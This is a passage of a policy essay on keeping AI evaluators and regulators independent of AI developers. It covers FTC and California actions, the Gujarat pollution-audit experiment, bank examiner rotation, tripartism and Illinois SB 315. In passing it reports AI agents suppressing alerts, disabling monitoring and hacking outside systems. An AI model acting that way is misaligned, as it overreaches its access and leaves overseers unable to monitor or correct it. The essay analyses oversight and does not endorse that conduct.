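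Some evidence suggests that AI developers haven't co-opted the people who oversee them. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC subpoenaed both companies in mid-October for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites a source who told Axios that the agency also requested marketing materials and planned to question senior executives. The companies can challenge the subpoenas, but the FTC doesn't need their permission to investigate.

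The FTC may also demand information from METR. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* relayed a Reuters report that the agency expected to examine METR, and AI Central wrote that the agency planned to compel METR to testify. No one has publicly confirmed that METR has received a demand. CBS News reported that subpoenas to third parties would come later.

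METR has seen evidence that developers redacted from its public reports. A subpoena to METR might bring some of that evidence to an agency with legal powers, which would make it harder for developers to keep an embarrassing finding between themselves and their evaluator. However, developers might also show evaluators less if they expected the government to read it.

The FTC is more independent of the companies than of the White House. Ferguson attended the signing of the accord and belongs to the White House's AI task force. An FTC official said of the investigation, "We're not telling them to stop", according to a French translation of his remarks in ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*. In August, Ferguson said that FTC enforcement on AI focused on companies whose marketing promised more than their products delivered. An investigation with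 that focus could punish a developer that lied about its safeguards but might leave alone one that took the same risks openly.

California has gone further by suing OpenAI. In the suit, filed on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure places to test models, and Bonta is also seeking $2,500 per violation, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so an order to change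 its practices would matter far more to OpenAI.

California sued OpenAI despite a strong financial reason not to. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a large budget deficit into a surplus. This made California a likely place for economic dependence to keep an overseer from acting, so the lawsuit is evidence that such dependence is not enough on its own.

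The suit also shows how voluntary disclosure can help both sides. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI cites its publication of an independent report on the Hugging Face attack as evidence of openness, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A company that co-opts its critics hopes to use their credibility in this way, but the independent report didn't prevent the suit.

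Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily edited messages. OpenAI says that it has cooperated constructively and that California has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has tested Bonta's claims, but if they are true, METR has learned more from Anthropic by agreement than California has learned from OpenAI, even though the state has the legal power to demand information.

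Both the FTC and California are relying on general laws, much as Dickinson recommends. These laws already applied to AI developers, who had no chance to write them to suit themselves. But the authorities began to use them forcefully only after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. That delay would do much more harm if the first serious accident were also the worst.

The European Commission has powers it can use earlier. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information, and can fine one that refuses or gives a misleading answer. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. These powers apply even to developers that refuse to sign the voluntary code of practice, as Meta did. But officials have to know which documents to request, and be willing to act on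 what they find while a release is still easy to stop.

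## Which arrangements make co-optation harder?

An auditor who has worked inside a company could tell officials which documents to request, but the company usually hires that auditor. The best evidence on how to keep such auditors honest comes from an experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly audit for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

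*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards did little. Auditors working under the ordinary system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of a proper one, so some auditors probably invented their readings.

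The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new system for two years. It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the factory.
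4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining.

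The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. More accurate audits gave a factory little reason to change unless it expected the regulator to act on them.

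The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They had too few factories to test each one separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. If auditors had received higher fees but factories had still chosen them, the auditors could have kept the extra money and written the same reports. If auditors had been randomly assigned but nobody had repeated their measurements, factories could still have bribed them. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests this change had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

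Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. They warned that its effects might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### Changing the overseer

Gujarat's three-year limit on using the same auditor did not make the audits reliable. Factories still chose their auditors, so a new auditor had the same reason to please the factory as the old one.

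Rotation may work better when the company doesn't choose the replacement. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks on a schedule set by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and that banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. The schedule kept banks from avoiding the stricter federal supervisors, though state supervisors partly offset the downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

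Expecting a successor can also make people more candid. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied loan officers at a commercial bank, who tended not to report bad news that reflected poorly on their ability. When officers expected a colleague to take over their borrowers, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, because admitting a problem did less damage to an officer's career than having a successor expose it. An evaluator who had overlooked a fault at an AI developer might respond the same way, though the loan officers worked for the bank and judged its borrowers, not the bank itself.

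Changing overseers also adds chance. Morais, Seru and colleagues (2024) found that a bank's rating depended partly on who examined it, which made its capital and lending less predictable. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found lasting differences in strictness between examiners in ratings from 2005 to 2023. Unexpected leniency was associated with more risk-taking later. These studies didn't test rotation, but they suggest that it would protect the public from having a lenient examiner permanently, though it would sometimes remove a strict one.

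Agencies have nevertheless adopted rotation as a precaution. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set a five-year limit on examiners' assignments, according to JD Supra's *CFPB limits examiner term limits to five years*. The Government Accountability Office urged the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to rotate the case managers who oversee large banks, Starling Insights reported.

Rotating a whole team of AI evaluators every year would be wasteful, because they need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields for this reason. An alternative would be to keep the main team and regularly change the people who repeat a sample of its work.

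### Giving a public-interest group the regulator's powers

Rotation can also prevent useful cooperation, as *Tripartism* points out, because regulators and companies learn to cooperate through repeated dealings. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, looked for a way to keep that cooperation without letting it turn into capture. They began with an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which a regulator and a company each choose how to behave. The figures show how much pollution the company removes in a year and what the rules cost it:

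| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Company acts in good faith** | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| **Company evades** | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

If neither side trusts the other, the regulator is strict and the company evades, so the company removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. Both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. They can maintain that result over many years if the regulator becomes strict whenever the company evades. But a captured regulator may stay flexible even when the company evades, and the company then removes only 50 tons and saves $1 million.

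In this model, some sympathy for the company can be useful. A regulator who cares somewhat about the company's costs is less likely to demand expensive equipment when the company has already met the law's purpose. Ayres and Braithwaite call this efficient capture because both sides can benefit from it.

Tripartism is a proposal to prevent the harmful kinds of co-optation by adding a public-interest group to the dealings between regulator and company. The group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and can sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator fails to act. When tripartism was proposed, most Australian states already had a similar arrangement for workplace safety. Union safety representatives could accompany the government inspector, receive the inspection report and pursue enforcement themselves.

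Third parties also make capture more expensive. Suppose a company would save $1 million by evading regulation, and winning over the regulator costs $400,000. The company comes out $600,000 ahead. If it also had to win over two public-interest groups at $400,000 each, it would spend $1.2 million and lose $200,000.

However, a company may capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite want the group to be replaceable, because a guardian appointed to watch it would also need watching. Other groups should be able to compete for its place, and its members should have enough information to notice when their leader has become too close to the company and the power to vote that leader out. If a company captured every existing group, outsiders would have a reason to form a new one.

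The group also needs money to hire experts, since a right to read technical records is of little use to people who can't understand them. An overzealous group might insist on strict enforcement when cooperation would achieve more.

### Who chooses the auditor in Illinois?

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is a chance to apply these lessons to AI. The bill passed the state's House by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley (2026) sees SB 315 as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which developers must both describe their safety processes and show that they work as intended.

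Under the Illinois law, a large developer chooses its own auditor. It must retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" each year, according to DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the law. But the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer also may not have financial interests in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

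These rules exclude some unsuitable auditors, but an auditor who passes them may still want to be hired again next year. Gujarat's auditors also had to meet technical standards and risked losing their certificates if they lied, but that wasn't enough while the factories chose and paid them.

SB 315 has stronger provisions on access to information. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, identifies important departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends that copy to state officials. The attorney general, who alone can enforce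 the law, therefore starts with the version the developer redacted.

The law also leaves little room for tripartism. It gives private groups no right to sue, and it exempts some information from the state's freedom of information law. If the Midas Project believed a developer had broken its own safety framework, as it believed of OpenAI in February 2026, it could complain to the attorney general but couldn't sue under SB 315.

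Since the audits don't begin until January 2028, Illinois has time to amend the law. It could have a public body assign auditors, perhaps from a list like California's new registry, and pay a second team to repeat part of each audit. The repeat checks would work best on narrow questions, such as whether a developer had run a promised test, because two competent evaluators might reasonably disagree about broader ones, like whether a model is likely to deceive its developer.

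A federal law could replace the audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires, and Wilson Sonsini thinks the audits may make SB 315 more vulnerable to a federal challenge than other states' laws. But under SB 315, a developer can follow a federal standard instead only if that standard has matching requirements for risk assessments and independent audits.

### Seven remedies

Each remedy makes an overseer less dependent on the developer for information, money or the power to impose consequences. The table shows the closest arrangement to each for AI in late 2026.

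| Remedy | Dependence reduced | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal right of access** | Information | In force for the European Commission; Illinois auditors from 2028 |
| **Assignment by a third party** | Money and information | Not in SB 315 or the companies' own programmes |
| **Levy in place of fees** | Money | Illinois charges developers fees, but they hire their own auditors |
| **Publication without permission** | Consequences | METR at Anthropic, with redactions |
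| **Cooling-off period** | Money, through future jobs | None known for AI evaluators |
| **Protection for staff** | Information | In force in California and Connecticut, but not designed for talking to evaluators |
| **More than one supplier of tools** | Information | No known requirement |

A legal right of access matters most when a developer wants to refuse. With such a right, Britain's AI Security Institute could have insisted on testing the Claude model that Anthropic withheld from it in September. But more people would then hold valuable secrets, and attackers have already stolen a key from METR. Developers could also stop offering more than the law requires. Anthropic might give an auditor only what is reasonably necessary under the law and end the freer conversations that METR's researchers now have with its staff.

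If a third party assigned evaluators, a developer could not reward a lenient one with more work. The third party could make poor matches, for example by moving an evaluator that knew OpenAI's systems well to Google, where it would have to learn new ones. If the third party were the Standards Authority planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies might regain influence over who evaluates them.

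A levy on developers would separate an auditor's income from its conclusions. Suppose ten developers each paid $3 million a year into a public fund that paid for all their audits. An auditor could criticise any of them without losing a fee. But developers could lobby to keep the levy low, and auditors with too little funding might skip the expensive work, as many did in Gujarat. METR already has similar independence because it doesn't accept money from AI companies, but it relies on donors continuing to give.

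If evaluators can publish without the developer's permission, regulators, courts and customers can learn about a problem in time to act. But a report can also help hackers or reveal trade secrets, so a neutral official might have to settle disputes over redactions, which could delay an urgent warning. Common expectations about what reports should include would also help readers notice when something was missing. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes principles for all kinds of evaluators, whose disclosure practices now vary with their positions and interests.

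Cooling-off periods address evaluators' hopes of a better-paid job at the company they are evaluating. After Detroit's banks collapsed in 1933, Senator James Couzens proposed barring federal examiners from bank jobs for two years after they left the government. Supervisory officials objected strongly. One examiner, Alfred Leyburn, testified that new examiners had nothing to look forward to unless they could go into a bank. Paying AI evaluators during the waiting period could make such a ban easier to accept. Apollo Research removes staff with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer, but this policy only addresses shares they already own, not jobs they might want later.

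Protecting staff from retaliation would help evaluators learn what isn't in the records. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026. Most of Illinois's SB 315, including its protections for staff, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will also require large developers to keep an anonymous reporting channel and tell employees each month what has happened to their reports.

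California's whistleblower protections mainly cover reports to public authorities and to people within the company who can investigate. An engineer who tells an embedded evaluator about a disabled monitoring system may not have the same protection. A law could extend that protection to conversations with approved evaluators. Companies would reasonably worry about employees using it as an excuse to leak unrelated secrets, so it might cover only safety information that the evaluator had permission to receive.

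Tools from more than one supplier would make it harder for a developer to hold up an investigation by refusing access to its model. They would also let evaluators check one model's analysis against another's, though shared blind spots would limit the benefit. Evaluators could repeat only part of the analysis. In the Hugging Face investigation, repeating 20%, the same share as in Gujarat, would have meant checking about 260 of the 1,300 transcripts. The main requirements are computing and time to adapt the work to a second model. An evaluator could also keep an open-weight model as a backup, even if it was less capable.

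### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

The main objection to these remedies is that few people outside the companies have the skill to evaluate advanced AI. This is a serious objection because the shortage affects penalties as well as the quality of the work. A regulator with only three qualified evaluators might hesitate to disqualify one for a lenient report. Random assignment would also achieve less, since each developer would soon be assigned the same evaluators again. Cooling-off periods could make the shortage worse.

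Gujarat had less of this problem. More certified auditors applied to join the new system than it needed, partly because the terms were attractive. Better pay and reliable access might also draw more people into AI evaluation, but the newcomers would need years to gain the experience that many of Gujarat's auditors already had.

The shortage of specialists is less serious for some tasks. Checking whether a company followed its own procedures, which is much of what SB 315 requires, takes less specialised knowledge than judging whether a model is hiding its intentions. General auditors could do much of the procedural checking and leave the judgements about models to the few specialists. Repeat checks also use specialists efficiently, because a small expert team can deter careless work by many auditors if the auditors don't know which results the team will recheck.

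Public money could also pay for expertise that overseers lack, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for public-interest groups. Governments would have to compete with AI companies' salaries, which METR already finds difficult. But they could give part of the work to experts in other fields. A biologist who doesn't know how to train a model can still judge whether a test of dangerous laboratory skills is realistic, and an experienced fraud investigator may be better than a machine learning researcher at noticing when a manager is avoiding a question.

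Some remedies need hardly any new experts, so a legislature could adopt them while qualified evaluators are still scarce. It could protect staff who speak to evaluators, or stop developers from blocking unfavourable reports. These changes would help existing evaluators first. For example, METR's six researchers at Anthropic could learn more from each conversation if nobody they spoke to feared losing their job.
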